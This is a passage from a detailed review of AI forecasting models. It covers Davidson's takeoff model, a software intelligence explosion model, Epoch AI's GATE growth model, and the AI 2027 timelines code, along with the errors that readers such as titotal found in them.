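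The seventh input is how far running an AI system more can substitute for training a larger one. OpenAI had found that generating 100 answers to a maths problem and picking the best helped as much as making the AI system 30 times larger. A developer with plenty of chips might therefore reach full automation before anyone could afford a 10³⁶ FLOP training run. Including this possibility made Davidson's best-guess date about five years earlier.

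Epoch AI fairly calls the ranking "superficial". An input with a wide range will rank high partly because its author was unsure of it, and changing one input at a time cannot show how inputs interact. The ranking page is still the most useful one for a sceptic with ten minutes, because the top two inputs are also among those with the weakest evidence.

The published descriptions of the model disagree in places. The mathematical description gives medians of 2045 for full automation and 3.6 years for takeoff, while the report gives 2043 and 2.9 years. Davidson states the training requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms, and Epoch AI in terms of 2022 algorithms. In the report, no random draw can fall outside the conservative and aggressive values, but the instructions in Epoch AI's code repository treat those values as 5th and 95th percentiles. Some of these differences may be left over from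 earlier drafts, since Davidson was still presenting the work as a draft in the March 2023 talk recorded in GovAI's *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*. The differences are small compared with the model's own uncertainty, but the public repository lists 692 changes and no numbered releases, which makes it hard to tell which version of the program produced 2043 and which produced 2045.

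### Changing the training requirement and the gap

When the draft came out, Daniel Kokotajlo, later of the AI Futures Project, published his own run of the model to see whether it could reproduce a story he had written in 2021 about the next five years of AI. Starting from the best-guess preset, he cut the training requirement from 10³⁶ to 3 × 10²⁹ FLOP. He also reduced the gap from 10,000 to 100, reasoning that a lower requirement leaves less room for a wide gap, and doubled the returns to software research from 1.25 to 2.5, which he considered closer to the data. With these settings, AI could do 4% of AI research tasks in 2024 and 32% in 2026, and runaway progress began in mid-2028, sixteen years earlier than in the preset.

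Most of the shift comes from the smaller increase in training compute that Kokotajlo's settings require. The largest training run at the time used about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Under Davidson's settings, AI can do 20% of tasks at 10³² FLOP, about 30 million times more. Under Kokotajlo's, it can do so at 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, 1,000 times more. Going from 20% to all tasks then takes another factor of 100, compared with 10,000 under Davidson's settings, and software progress covers that gap faster.

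Kokotajlo was pleased enough with the match to adopt the result as the official version of his story. The match is weak evidence for the story, because he entered the training requirement he had in mind when he wrote it. The exercise showed that his picture was consistent with a worked-out economic model, and it gave other people three numbers to dispute. One commenter replied that many safety researchers would put the training requirement near 10³¹ FLOP and that Davidson's default lay far out in the tail of their views.

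Narrowing the gap alone shortens takeoff but makes it start later, because weaker AI systems have done less to speed up the research before it. If the training requirement stays at 10³⁶ FLOP and the gap shrinks from 10,000 to 100, for example, AI does not reach 20% of tasks until 10³⁴ FLOP. Davidson tried different settings and found, as a rule of thumb, that shortening takeoff by two years this way delays full automation by three. A visitor who sets every slider to its "aggressive" end for takeoff speed may therefore get a later date for full automation than expected.

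The report's comparison of requirements changes both inputs at once. Full automation arrives in 2038 instead of 2044 with 10³³ FLOP and a gap of 1,000, and in 2050 with 10³⁹ FLOP and a gap of a million. Davidson lists 2050 as eight years earlier than the biological anchors date, but gives that date as 2062, which is twelve years later. One of these three figures must be wrong, and finding out which would require rerunning the model.

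### Summaries, reviews and rebuilt versions

Most people learned about the model through a summary. Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares the gradual but fast progress in the model to skiing down Mount Everest, whose slope is also continuous. It describes the starting point as AI that can do 20% of "all human jobs", whereas Davidson's definition covers only cognitive tasks.

The YouTube channel Rational Animations made a video about the model and sent viewers to the playground. Its script, by Liu and Writer, explains the Monte Carlo method accurately and reports the median date of 2043 for full automation and the median takeoff of about three years. It then subtracts the second figure from the first to tell viewers that AI could automate 20% of labour by 2040, but the simulation's median year for that milestone is 2038. Subtracting the medians does not work here because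 runs with late dates tend to have long takeoffs, and the calculation of takeoff length drops the latest runs. The script also says that it is very hard to find realistic inputs that put full automation much after 2060. Yet in a fifth of the draws from Davidson's own ranges, full automation comes after 2070. Davidson claimed only that avoiding full automation by 2060 probably requires both a very high training requirement and a narrow gap.

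Reviewers questioned the model's assumptions. Trent Kannegieter wrote a long review with five arguments for later dates, presented it to Davidson, and posted it publicly with Davidson's encouragement. Other commenters on the draft asked how the model handles displaced workers and firms' incentives to invest. Davidson answered that the model moves workers to new tasks instantly, which would be wrong if an AI system took over a whole occupation, and that leaving out firms' incentives was a significant weakness.

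The playground's design also limited what users could test. In 2025 one forecaster, updating the model with newer measurements, wanted to assume that algorithms improve threefold a year. The playground sets this rate indirectly, with one slider for the growth of research inputs and another for the returns to them, so the forecaster had to work backwards. With returns of 1.25, inputs must grow 2.4-fold a year, because 2.4^1.25 is about 3. The forecaster also found the page too coarse for year-by-year scenarios and moved the calculation into a spreadsheet. The spreadsheet allowed finer control but left out the feedback from automation to research, the main thing Davidson had added to Cotra's approach, so the forecaster put the speed-up back in by hand for the final year.

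### A smaller model of software progress

Two years later, Davidson and Houlden (2025) modeled only the last stretch in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, starting on the day an AI company has systems that can do all its research. They assume 30 AI systems for every human researcher, each thinking 30 times as fast, and hold the company's computing power constant. Progress can then come only from better software, which produces more and better AI researchers, who improve the software again.

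The model has three equations. Let *S* be the level of software, *L* the research labour and *C* the computing power for experiments. Leaving out the constants:

rate of improvement in *S* = *R*^*λ* × *S*^(1 − *β*)

*R* = *L*^*α* × *C*^(1 − *α*)

*L* = *S*

Here *R* is total research input, *λ* reflects the waste when many researchers work in parallel, *β* is how quickly improvements get harder to find, and *α* is the importance of labour relative to computing power. Together, the equations imply that each doubling of software takes 2^(*β* − *λα*) times as long as the one before. Doublings therefore get faster if *r* = *λα*/*β* is above 1 and slower if it is below 1.

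Davidson and Houlden estimate that *r* lies between 0.4 and 3.6, with a median of 1.2. They also assume that software has a ceiling 6 to 16 orders of magnitude above its starting level, and that *r* falls by the same amount with every doubling until it reaches zero at the ceiling. If the ceiling is ten orders of magnitude away, software can double about 33 times, and an *r* of 1.2 drops below 1 after five or six doublings. Acceleration would then end after a roughly fiftyfold improvement, long before software reached the ceiling, although progress would still be fast.

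The speed of progress depends largely on the third main input, the initial speed-up, which they put at between 2 and 32 times the pace of 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They attribute half of recent AI progress to software and half to extra computing power, so software improving eight times as fast would by itself produce about four years of ordinary progress in one year. This is consistent with their simulations, which give a 60% chance of at least three years' progress within a year. They put the chance of at least ten years' progress at 20%.

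They released the model as a paper with pseudocode, a plain-language outline of the program, and a small web tool where readers enter their own inputs. The tool runs on Streamlit, software that turns a Python script into a web page. The release is much easier to understand than the 2023 site, partly because it addresses a narrower question, leaving out chip research, growing investment and the years of partial automation.

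Because the model is so simple, much of what people dispute about it cannot be changed with the sliders. The second equation assumes that extra research labour can always make up for scarce computing power, at a diminishing rate. In the 2023 model, a shortage of computing power for experiments could cap progress however much labour there was. Davidson and Houlden call their assumption important and discuss it at length, but changing the main inputs does not remove it. Under the LessWrong version of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, one reader objected that the function is simple while estimating its inputs takes 40 pages, and that the paper does too little to stress how crude those estimates are. The paper does describe the model as a back-of-the-envelope calculation and says that its exact numbers are "obviously not to be trusted", but it also puts the 60% and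 20% in bold on its first page of text.

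## GATE, an economic growth model run in the browser

In March 2025 Epoch AI released Growth and AI Transition Endogenous (GATE), a model that simulates the world economy from 2025 onwards as AI takes over more of its work. GATE calculates the growth of AI investment, which Davidson set by hand in the Full Takeoff Model. This is why the name includes "endogenous", the economists' term for a quantity determined by a model's own equations. The team hoped that economists and AI researchers would use GATE to argue about the same set of assumptions.

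*GATE* (Erdil, Potlogea, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2025) sets out the model's equations. A playground let visitors change the parameters within fixed ranges, watch the graphs redraw, and save several runs to compare side by side. Epoch AI also documented why it chose the default settings and published comments by an outside economist, Ben Golub.

### From investment to automation and back

GATE has three parts, which form a loop. In the first, investment buys effective compute. Money can go into AI chips, or into research that makes chips and algorithms more efficient. Adding chips quickly is expensive, because factories take years to build. With the default settings, the cost of a year's expansion is

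spending = *V* × ((1 + 2*g*)⁴ − 1) / 8

where *V* is what the existing chips would cost at today's prices and *g* is the computing power added, as a multiple of the existing stock. The defaults imply that *V* is about $10 billion. Epoch AI's starting figure of $200 billion a year therefore adds about 1.3 times the existing stock, and spending ten times as much only doubles that addition.

The second part converts effective compute into a share of tasks that AI can do. GATE starts with 10% of tasks automated. The share stays there until the largest training run reaches about 4 × 10³⁰ FLOP, then rises steadily with each tenfold increase, reaching 100% at about 3 × 10³⁶. Letting AI systems think for longer can make up for a training run up to 300 times too small. GATE uses the compute left over from training to run "digital workers", whose number depends on how much compute each task needs.

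The third part is a standard growth model. It combines human and digital work across all tasks, and then combines the total with buildings and machines to give the world's output. As in Davidson's formula, *ρ* sets how tightly the tasks that still need people hold back the rest. With GATE's default of −0.65 and a fixed stock of buildings and machines, the limit on output when a share *f* of tasks is automated is proportional to

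1 / (1 − *f*)^1.65

Going from 10% to 30% automation multiplies output by (0.9/0.7)^1.65, or about 1.5. If that takes two years, the economy grows more than 20% a year. Some of the extra output goes into more chips and research, which lead to further automation.

### Where the defaults come from

Epoch AI gives a reason for nearly every default, usually in a short paragraph with references. The defaults it considers most important are the training requirement, the gap over which automation happens, and the returns to hardware and software research.

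| Parameter | Default | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute for full automation | 3 × 10³⁶ FLOP | Cotra's biological anchors |
| Part of the distance from today's largest run over which automation rises | 55% | Guess that a decade of scaling brings substantial automation |
| Returns to hardware research | 5.2 | Davidson's estimate from chips sold in 2006–2022 |
| Returns to software research | 1.25 | Studies of several kinds of software, with estimates from 0.5 to 3 |
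| Largest possible gain from better algorithms | 10,000× | Guess that progress since 2014 will repeat itself |
| *ρ*, how tightly human tasks hold back the rest | −0.65 | Middle of a range from a review of economic studies |

GATE's economic defaults have a firmer basis than its AI defaults. For example, Epoch AI gets a world capital stock of $450 trillion by multiplying annual output by the share that people save and dividing by the rate at which capital wears out. The AI defaults rely heavily on earlier forecasts, so errors in those forecasts can carry over into GATE. Cotra stated her training requirement in terms of 2020 algorithms, while GATE measures effective compute relative to 2025 algorithms. Epoch AI does not mention converting between the two. If algorithms improved threefold a year in between, Cotra's requirement would be about 240 times smaller in 2025 terms.

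### One planner for the whole world

An imaginary "social planner" makes all the investment decisions in GATE. Each year the planner divides the world's output among consumption, ordinary capital, chips, hardware research and software research, and divides computing power between training AI systems and running them. The planner aims to maximize the lifetime welfare of an average household, which values consumption next year about 5% less than consumption now.

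These seven shares form two sets that must each add up to 100%, so the planner has five free choices a year. The program plans 160 years ahead, so it has 800 numbers to choose, and it normally reports the first 80 years. No formula gives the best choice, so the program uses gradient descent. It starts with a guess, calculates which small changes to the numbers would raise welfare, makes them, and repeats until the gains become negligible.

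Gradient descent can stop at a plan that is better than any similar plan but far from the best one. The paper's appendix does not explain how the team avoided this. It contains a bracketed drafting note, apparently left in by accident, suggesting that somebody add an explanation if there is one. In an early version of the documentation, Epoch AI advised users who got a strange result to change the parameters slightly and see whether the result changed a lot.

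GATE assumes a single planner, which avoids having to guess how AI companies will compete. Golub pointed out that, apart from research spillovers, sufficiently complete markets would produce the same solution as a planner. But GATE's planner also has perfect foresight. It knows from the first year that AI will be able to do every task, and how much compute each one requires, so it invests long before the returns arrive. The model also leaves out companies that waste money duplicating a rival's training run, or that hold back because competitors will copy their discoveries.

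GATE also cannot forecast wages, prices or interest rates, because the planner allocates everything directly. Erdil and colleagues regret this partly because market prices reflect expectations, so comparing them with the model's prices would have been an early test of the model. GATE has two extreme settings for workers whose tasks AI takes over. By default, they all move immediately to tasks that still need people, and in the alternative they never work again.

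Three optional settings, all off by default, make the model more conservative. One is the switch to workers who never move. Another makes the planner underestimate the returns to research, as a company might if it could not capture all the benefits. The third makes the planner unsure how many tasks AI will ever be able to do.

### What the default run predicts

Epoch AI's launch post, *GATE* (2025), reported that growth during automation runs at 2 to 20 times its usual rate of about 3% a year, and that even cautious settings provide enough compute to automate most tasks within two decades. Potlogea and Ho (2025) published the detailed results in June in *AI and explosive growth redux* and described what had surprised them.

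The first surprise was how early growth takes off. With the default settings, it passes 20% a year when AI can do only 30% of tasks, and 30%, a common threshold for "explosive" growth, when AI can do between 50% and 70%. Potlogea and Ho had expected the remaining human tasks to hold the economy back more than this, but the formula above shows why they do not. At *ρ* = −5, the tightest setting the playground allowed, going from 10% to 30% automation still raises the limit on output by about a fifth, or about 10% a year if it takes two years. The forecast therefore depends heavily on how fast automation happens, which depends on how much the planner invests.

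The second surprise was how much the planner invests. It spends $25 trillion on AI in 2025, about 24% of world output. *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition* (Wachter and Wachter, 2026) reports that the five largest American technology firms spent $380 billion on all their capital projects that year. Potlogea and Ho explain the planner's choice by noting that the world's workers earn about $50 trillion a year, much of which AI could capture, so speeding up full automation is worth a huge sum. Under the cost formula, spending the whole $25 trillion on chips would add only about 5.4 times the existing stock. The planner spends 125 times the actual amount to get about four times as many new chips.

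Potlogea and Ho do not believe the near-term numbers, and call the default run's 23% growth in the world economy in 2027 "extremely unlikely". When they turned on all three cautious settings, growth was still 12% a year at 40% automation, similar to the fastest growth of East Asian economies in the twentieth century, and it became explosive at around full automation. Making the planner undervalue research barely changed investment in 2025, but adding uncertainty about automation reduced that investment from 24% of output to about 15%.

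They are not sure why the model's investment is so far from the real figure. Companies may be investing too little, or investors may see obstacles that the model leaves out. Potlogea and Ho take the results as some evidence for the first explanation, but the evidence is weak because even the "uncertain" planner is far more confident than real investors. In their test, the planner gives a 50% chance that AI will eventually do every task, but knows exactly how much compute each task would need.

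Their broader, more moderate conclusion is that nobody should be very confident that explosive growth is either impossible or certain. They acknowledge objections from sceptics, who complain that GATE leaves out robots and the slow spread of new technology. They also acknowledge that some AI researchers think it is too cautious, since it allows no progress in technologies other than AI and cannot represent a case where AI systems rapidly improve their own software without extreme growth in the whole economy.

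Epoch AI tells readers to treat GATE's results as conditional on the model's assumptions, not as Epoch AI's own forecasts. AI Frontiers' *The Quadrillion-Dollar Disagreement on AI and the Economy* (2026) nevertheless includes a 2025 estimate of world output from Epoch AI in its chart of growth forecasts, alongside figures from Goldman Sachs and the OECD.

### What outside economists made of it

In his review, Golub recommended publication and thought a leading economics journal might accept the paper. He especially liked the distinction between better hardware, which helps only newly installed chips, and better software, which improves every chip at once.

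Golub's main criticism was that *ρ* never changes. AI systems that make experienced staff more productive today may later manage or replace them, and he thought that letting *ρ* change could alter the model's main predictions. Erdil and colleagues list the same limitation and cite the study that Golub recommended. Golub also questioned the idea that companies underinvest in AI research, arguing that they ignore the risks they create for others as well as the benefits. Potlogea and Ho mention this point only in a parenthesis.

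Golub wanted the main text to explain how the team solved the model, but that explanation is still in an appendix. He also suggested adding a very simple version of the model, because after reading the paper he could not have explained its central idea to a colleague in a short conversation. He found the playground's curves too jagged and proposed smoothing them, as long as Epoch AI disclosed it. Smoothing would make the graphs easier to read, but jagged lines can be a useful sign that gradient descent has gone wrong.

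The economists Seth Benzell and Andrey Fradkin discussed GATE in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, an episode of their podcast. They put the chance of 23% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and reading the paper hardly changed their minds. They also tried the playground. When Fradkin reduced the gap parameter from 55% to 40%, which means that automation needs about 40 times more compute to start, the surge in growth moved from 2027 to 2028. He distrusted a result that depended so much on a number nobody knows.

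Benzell then entered the most pessimistic values the page would accept and still got 10% growth in 2030. This is a more serious problem for a public tool than an implausible default, because visitors who expect no surge in growth should be able to enter their assumptions and see what they imply. Epoch AI does suggest capping the share of tasks that AI can ever do, but adds that a high cap changes little before it takes effect.

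Benzell's other complaint was about saving. GATE derives the saving rate from the planner's preferences, but he had told Tamay Besiroglu, a co-author of GATE, a year earlier that users should be able to set it themselves. Benzell argued that saving depends on who earns the money and on government deficits, and that full automation would move all income from workers to owners of capital. This is a good objection, since investment drives so much of the forecast. Epoch AI has answered a smaller objection, that Benzell could not tell why 10% of tasks start out automated. The documentation explains that the figure comes from the share of world output spent on running AI systems.

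Fradkin and Benzell ended up valuing GATE mainly as a way for technologists and economists to talk to each other, because it makes its assumptions explicit.

### Checking the program

The paper and the documentation sometimes describe different models. The clearest case is the returns to hardware research, one of the parameters that Epoch AI says matter most. The documentation uses Davidson's figure of 5.2. The paper defines the returns as the ratio of two numbers, 0.14 and 0.0769, which is only 1.8. Epoch AI had reduced the first number to allow for rising research costs but calculated the second from the first number's original value.

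The optional settings have similar problems. Suppose the planner thinks there is a 50% chance that AI can do at most half of all tasks, a 30% chance that it can do at most 80%, and a 20% chance that it can do all of them. When AI passes the halfway mark, the first possibility is ruled out. The paper's rule then raises the other two to 60% and 40%, but the documentation's worked example gives 55% and 45%. According to the documentation, setting the research penalty to 5 also cuts investment by a fifth, but its formula divides investment by five, which is a cut of four-fifths.

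Readers could settle these questions by looking at the code, but Epoch AI does not appear to have published it. Visitors to the playground could only change the model's assumptions and see the results. On GitHub, Epoch AI shares the server code for its earlier interactive model, the Direct Approach, and the code for several of its papers. The GATE documentation links to a notebook for one input, the size of the largest training run in 2025.

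The playground also seems to be gone. The web address given for it in the paper now leads to a page of documentation. In an earlier version of that documentation, Epoch AI began by introducing the playground and asked users to report bugs. In the later version, it kept the structure and the thanks to the people who built the interactive tool, but removed any mention of a playground and the advice about testing strange results. It also added the reasons for the defaults, which the earlier version had left to the paper. In its *2025 impact report* (2026), Epoch AI calls GATE the most complete macroeconomic model of AI automation it knows of, and says the model still has to be fitted to real-world data. The report does not mention the playground either.

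Anyone checking the 23% figure now would have to choose a value for the returns to hardware research and then write a new program from the paper's equations.

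## The AI 2027 timelines code and the errors readers found

Readers who doubt GATE's results can check only its equations. The AI Futures Project published its timelines code with the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025, and within two months readers had found errors in the code.

The AI 2027 scenario is a month-by-month story in which AI systems take over AI research during 2027. One of the research supplements explaining its assumptions, *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025), estimates when the leading AI company will have a superhuman coder. This is an AI system that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can do, 30 times as fast, and the company must be able to run 30 copies of it for every human engineer on 5% of its computing budget. Three professional forecasters from the company FutureSearch added their own estimates.

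### Two methods and their parameters

The simpler method extends a trend in time horizons. An AI system's time horizon is the length of the tasks it completes at a given success rate, measured by how long they take a skilled human. METR had found that Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet had an 80% time horizon of 15 minutes, meaning it completed about 80% of tasks that take a skilled human 15 minutes. The method estimates how many times 15 minutes must double to reach the time horizon of a superhuman coder, and how long the doublings will take.

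| Parameter | Lifland | Jurkovic |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizon at the start | 15 minutes | 15 minutes |
| Time horizon a superhuman coder needs | 10 years (1 month to 1,200 years) | 1.5 months (16 hours to 2 years) |
| Time for the first doubling | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) | 4.5 months (2.5 to 9) |
| Chance that doublings keep a steady pace | 45% | 50% |
| Chance that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 45% | 40% |
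| Chance that each doubling takes 10% more time than the last | 10% | 10% |
| Speed of algorithmic progress once a superhuman coder exists, compared with 2024 | 8.5× | 5.5× |

The ranges in brackets are 80% intervals, and the program samples from them in a Monte Carlo simulation. Task lengths are in working time, so Lifland's threshold of ten years means 20,000 hours. That is about 16 doublings from 15 minutes, which would take 73 months at a steady 4.5 months per doubling. Jurkovic's threshold of 1.5 months is about ten doublings away and would take 45 months. The program then adds a few months for making the system fast and cheap, subtracts about one month because companies have better AI systems than they release, and shortens the total to allow for AI speeding up AI research.

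Lifland put more weight on the other method, called benchmarks and gaps. It starts with a forecast of when AI systems will match the best human on RE-Bench, a set of AI engineering tasks from METR. Each forecaster then lists the gaps in ability that such a system would still have and estimates how many months of progress at the 2024 pace it would take to close them.

| Gap to cross | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
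|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large codebases | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| Vague instructions and no ready-made tests | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects at once | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Skills specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Speed and cost | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

These medians add up to about 43, 33 and 75 months. Lifland and Jurkovic say they had better data for the first gap and for speed and cost than for the other gaps, which they estimated much less rigorously. One objection in *Comments on AI 2027* is that people are poor at guessing what a job requires, so they discover new gaps once AI systems have crossed the old ones. According to the reply there, this does happen, but it was easier to see that earlier benchmarks fell far short of real coding work.

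Lifland's median for the superhuman coder was August 2027 by the time-horizon method and December 2028 by the gaps method. His all-things-considered forecast was 2030 because he expected most of what the models left out to cause delay. Jurkovic got 2027 from both methods and settled on 2028. FutureSearch got 2032 from the gaps method and settled on 2033. FutureSearch's *Superhuman coding in AI 2027* attributes the extra year to possible government intervention, stumbles by the leading companies, and companies not making a superhuman coder their first priority.

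The time-horizon program has about 300 lines. The repository, *AI 2027 Timelines and Takeoff Simulations* by uvafan, includes one script for each method and a text file where readers can enter their own parameters. The program is much easier to rerun than the Full Takeoff Model, but one reader noticed that it seemed to take its starting date from the computer's clock. If so, the same inputs could give a different forecast a month later.

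### A curve that always ends after 45 months

That reader was a computational physicist who writes online as titotal and published a long critique of the forecast in June 2025. titotal mainly criticized the case in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The forecast's write-up described this curve in one sentence without an equation, so titotal worked one out.

The first doubling takes 4.5 months, the second 4.05 and the third about 3.6. Adding up every doubling there could ever be gives

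4.5 + 4.5 × 0.9 + 4.5 × 0.9² + … = 4.5 / (1 − 0.9) = 45 months

Infinitely many doublings therefore fit into 45 months, and the time horizon becomes infinite around the beginning of 2029. If *H*₀ is the starting horizon, the horizon after *t* months is

*H* = *H*₀ × (1 − *t*/45)^(−6.6)

The formula gives meaningless answers for any date after the 45 months. Titotal used it to calculate the horizon for 2030 and got a complex number.

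The 45 months depend only on the length of the first doubling and the 10% reduction. The starting horizon and the horizon that a superhuman coder needs don't affect when the curve ends, and they have little effect on when it crosses the threshold. Lifland's threshold is about 80 times longer than Jurkovic's, which adds less than eight months to the wait when doublings shrink, compared with 28 months if every doubling took the same time.

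A Reddit user had already tried an extreme version of this test, changing the simulation's starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date for the superhuman coder was still the middle of 2026, and the median was 2035. An AI system with a 15-nanosecond horizon can do nothing, and it needs about 36 more doublings than Claude 3.7 Sonnet did. Those doublings take 13 years at a steady pace, but they add eight months on the curve with shrinking doubling times.

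This curve also strongly influenced the headline result. The median is the date by which half the runs have finished. Lifland gave the curve 45% of his runs, so if nearly all of those finish within a few years, only a small share of the other runs has to finish by then for the median to fall within those years.

Lifland and his colleagues replied in December 2025, in the AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*. They argued that a doubling gets easier because the AI system is more capable, so anyone who lowers the starting horizon should also lengthen the first doubling. Under their rule, with a starting horizon of 15 nanoseconds, the first doubling would take about 16 years and the superhuman coder would arrive about 160 years later than in the original run. Their answer is sensible, but the parameter file lists the starting horizon and the first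 doubling time separately, and a reader who changes one has no way of knowing that the other should change too.

In *Analyzing A Critique Of The AI 2027 Timeline Forecasts*, Zvi mostly defended the forecast but agreed that the test had exposed a fault, because nobody who believed in a 15-nanosecond horizon would give a superhuman coder a 5.8% chance of arriving in 2025. He thought the fault did no harm as long as the starting value stayed at 15 minutes.

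Titotal objected more broadly that the evidence could not support such a specific curve. The original program treated the 10% as exact, and the write-up did not explain the choice. METR's graph had only 11 data points. Titotal fitted two curves to them, each with three adjustable numbers, and could hardly tell the fits apart. Yet one reached an infinite horizon by 2030, and the other reached a horizon of a few months. Six curves, each with a plausible justification, put the superhuman coder anywhere from less than a year away to never.

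The AI Futures Project liked the six curves and said they would have fitted well on its own blog. It still defended accelerating growth, and by December it thought that 45% had been too low. Its main argument is that an AI system better than people at tasks of every length would have an infinite time horizon, because METR defines the horizon by how long tasks take people. If such a system is ever built, the horizon has to grow faster than any steady rate of doubling before then. The April write-up had mentioned this idea in a footnote that expressed doubt about it.

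The other argument is that long tasks depend on general skills such as planning and noticing mistakes, so an AI system that can manage a one-year project has most of what it needs for a two-year one. Lifland tested his intuitions by estimating how hard various steps would be, without first working out what his answers implied for the curve. Comparing steps of hours with steps of weeks implied that each doubling takes 7% less effort than the last, while comparing weeks with years implied 30%. He concluded that the curve was too aggressive for short tasks relative to long ones, but did not regard the exercise as strong evidence.

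These arguments make some acceleration plausible, but they don't establish when it begins or how fast it should go, and Lifland and Kokotajlo accepted that their choice of function was "fairly arbitrary". Titotal's best reply was that, near the end of the curve, the horizon grows from 1,000 years of work to 10,000 in about five weeks. No company could add much computing power or data in that time, and the program accounts for AI's help with research separately, so it's hard to see what would cause such a jump. The question was still open in August 2026, when AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast interview with Lifland, included a segment on when time horizons become infinite.

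### Code, text and graphs that did not match

Other problems were mismatches between the code and its written description. The gaps method was supposed to start from a forecast of RE-Bench scores. Lifland and Jurkovic fitted an S-shaped curve to past scores, assumed that it would level off at about 2.0, and calculated that AI systems would reach the level of the best human, a score of 1.5, in 2026. Titotal found nothing in the code that used RE-Bench data. Instead, the simulation drew the date from a range that each forecaster had entered. Lifland's ran from September 2025 to January 2031, and Jurkovic's from August 2025 to November 2026.

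Titotal first called this the clearest falsehood in the write-up because he thought it never listed the typed-in dates. A table in the RE-Bench section did list them. After Lifland pointed this out, titotal apologised, withdrew the word "falsehood" and added a note to the critique. He kept the milder complaint that readers would assume the fitted curve fed into the simulation.

The milder complaint is fair, though the AI Futures Project had a reasonable answer. The text gave a reason for departing from the fitted curve, and three forecasters could hardly have had different dates if all of them had used its output, so a careful reader could have worked out that the dates were not simply the curve's output. In December the project added a sentence saying that the fitted curve had informed the dates but was not their only source. It also agreed that the RE-Bench step served little purpose and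 dropped it from the next model. The step was left over from a version written before METR published its time-horizon trend.

The most widely shared example of a mismatch was a graph on the *AI 2027* website, which showed past AI systems as dots and a rising curve through them into 2027. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote the scenario, and Kokotajlo posted versions of the graph when new AI systems came out and noted that the new dots fell near the curve. Kokotajlo added that it was far too early to be sure.

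The AI Futures Project had plotted the curve separately from the forecasting program, using a simpler formula, to give a rough idea of the scenario. The curve's caption said that each doubling got 15% easier, whereas the program used 10%. The original graph placed Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 30 minutes instead of 15 and omitted the two earliest AI systems in METR's data, which fitted the curve worst. After titotal had raised the matter for several weeks, Lifland compared the curve with simulation runs that reached a superhuman coder in March 2027, the scenario's date, and agreed that it was not representative of them.

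Months later the project found that the curve did not match its caption. A mistake in the plotting code had applied the 15% to doublings of the horizon's logarithm, which made the curve rise too steeply in 2025. The project apologised and replaced the graph with one that includes real simulation runs. It also pointed out, correctly, that the mistake had weakened the project's case, because new AI systems would have looked further ahead of schedule against a typical run than against the steeper curve. But the forecasting program had not produced the curve, and people who saw the posts could easily have thought they were watching a test of that program.

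The most consequential error was in the formula for how AI speeds up AI research. Suppose AI makes algorithmic progress 1.1 times as fast today and will make it 8.5 times as fast when the superhuman coder arrives. The program raised this multiplier by equal percentages along the way, so halfway there it was

1.1 × √(8.5 / 1.1) = 3.06

Lifland had meant to apply the percentages to the excess over 1, as the project's three-parameter calculator later did. That gives a much smaller boost at the halfway point:

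1 + 0.1 × √(7.5 / 0.1) = 1.87

Titotal found the problem by running the formula backwards in time. The multiplier was meant to fall towards 1 in the past, when AI was no help, but in the code it falls below 1, which would mean that AI once slowed researchers down. The code implied that AI progress had sped up by about two-thirds since 2022, although Jurkovic estimated in the same write-up that AI tools had made algorithmic progress only 3% to 30% faster.

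Titotal took this to be a badly chosen equation, but Lifland checked and found that it was a coding mistake. A commenter under the critique had suggested a fix equivalent to the formula Lifland had intended, in which human progress stays constant and only the AI part grows. The corrected program also matches past time horizons better on the accelerating curve, which the AI Futures Project attributed largely to luck. Nobody had run the model backwards before publication, and the project admits that doing so would have exposed the bug.

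Several smaller corrections followed. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that the shrinking delay between finishing an AI system and releasing it was a sign of accelerating progress. Titotal showed that the shrinking delay instead makes the public trend look faster than the real one. If companies used to wait seven months and now wait one, public releases have been catching up with private progress. The project withdrew the argument and clarified that its "exponential" case also speeds up once AI starts helping with research.

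Lifland himself found another mistake, in the reasoning behind the speed-and-cost gap. He had estimated the gap at 6.9 months, but in a note dated December 2025 he explained that the two datasets he used should have given estimates of about nine months and almost two years.

### The unannounced update

Titotal had nearly finished the critique when new forecast results appeared on the website in early June under the heading "2025 May 7 update". Lifland had revised the program in response to suggestions from another reader, Peter Johnson, but had not told anyone. In his first reply to titotal, a long comment written with Kokotajlo, he apologised for "quietly updating the timelines forecast" and said he had been planning to announce the change. Kokotajlo had not yet studied the new version closely.

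The revision lengthened the forecast considerably.

| Lifland's median for a superhuman coder | Time-horizon method | Gaps method |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | August 2027 | December 2028 |
| May 2025 update | February 2029 | March 2030 |
| After the speed-up bug was fixed | November 2029 | not given |

Thirteen of the 18 months added to the time-horizon median came from a better treatment of diminishing returns. The new version assumes that each doubling of all past research effort produces the same amount of progress, as in Davidson's model. The other five months came from making accelerating growth unlikely at short horizons and more likely at long ones. Titotal thought this delayed acceleration was even harder to justify because recent data could no longer support it. Lifland answered that the argument from general skills is strongest for long tasks.

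Fixing the speed-up formula added nine months. In all, the corrections moved the time-horizon median 27 months later and lowered the chance of a superhuman coder by the end of 2027 from about 55% to about 30%. Most of the change came from Johnson's suggestions, which received much less attention than titotal's critique.

Lifland and Kokotajlo first replied that the critique would not move their overall median much, but Lifland later crossed this out and wrote that it plausibly would. According to the AI Futures Project, his median for artificial general intelligence moved from 2031 in April 2025 to 2033 in July, partly because of the corrections. It reached 2035 in November, when early results came in from the successor model. That model predicts full coding automation three to five years later than the *AI 2027* models did.

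The project had advertised payments for people who found mistakes, and it paid titotal and Johnson $500 each. It also improved its record-keeping. The repository has a separate folder for the May version, so readers can run both programs. Most later changes to the write-up are dated, and readers can compare it with *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, a copy on the Alignment Forum that remains close to the April text.

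### The argument over publishing a flawed model

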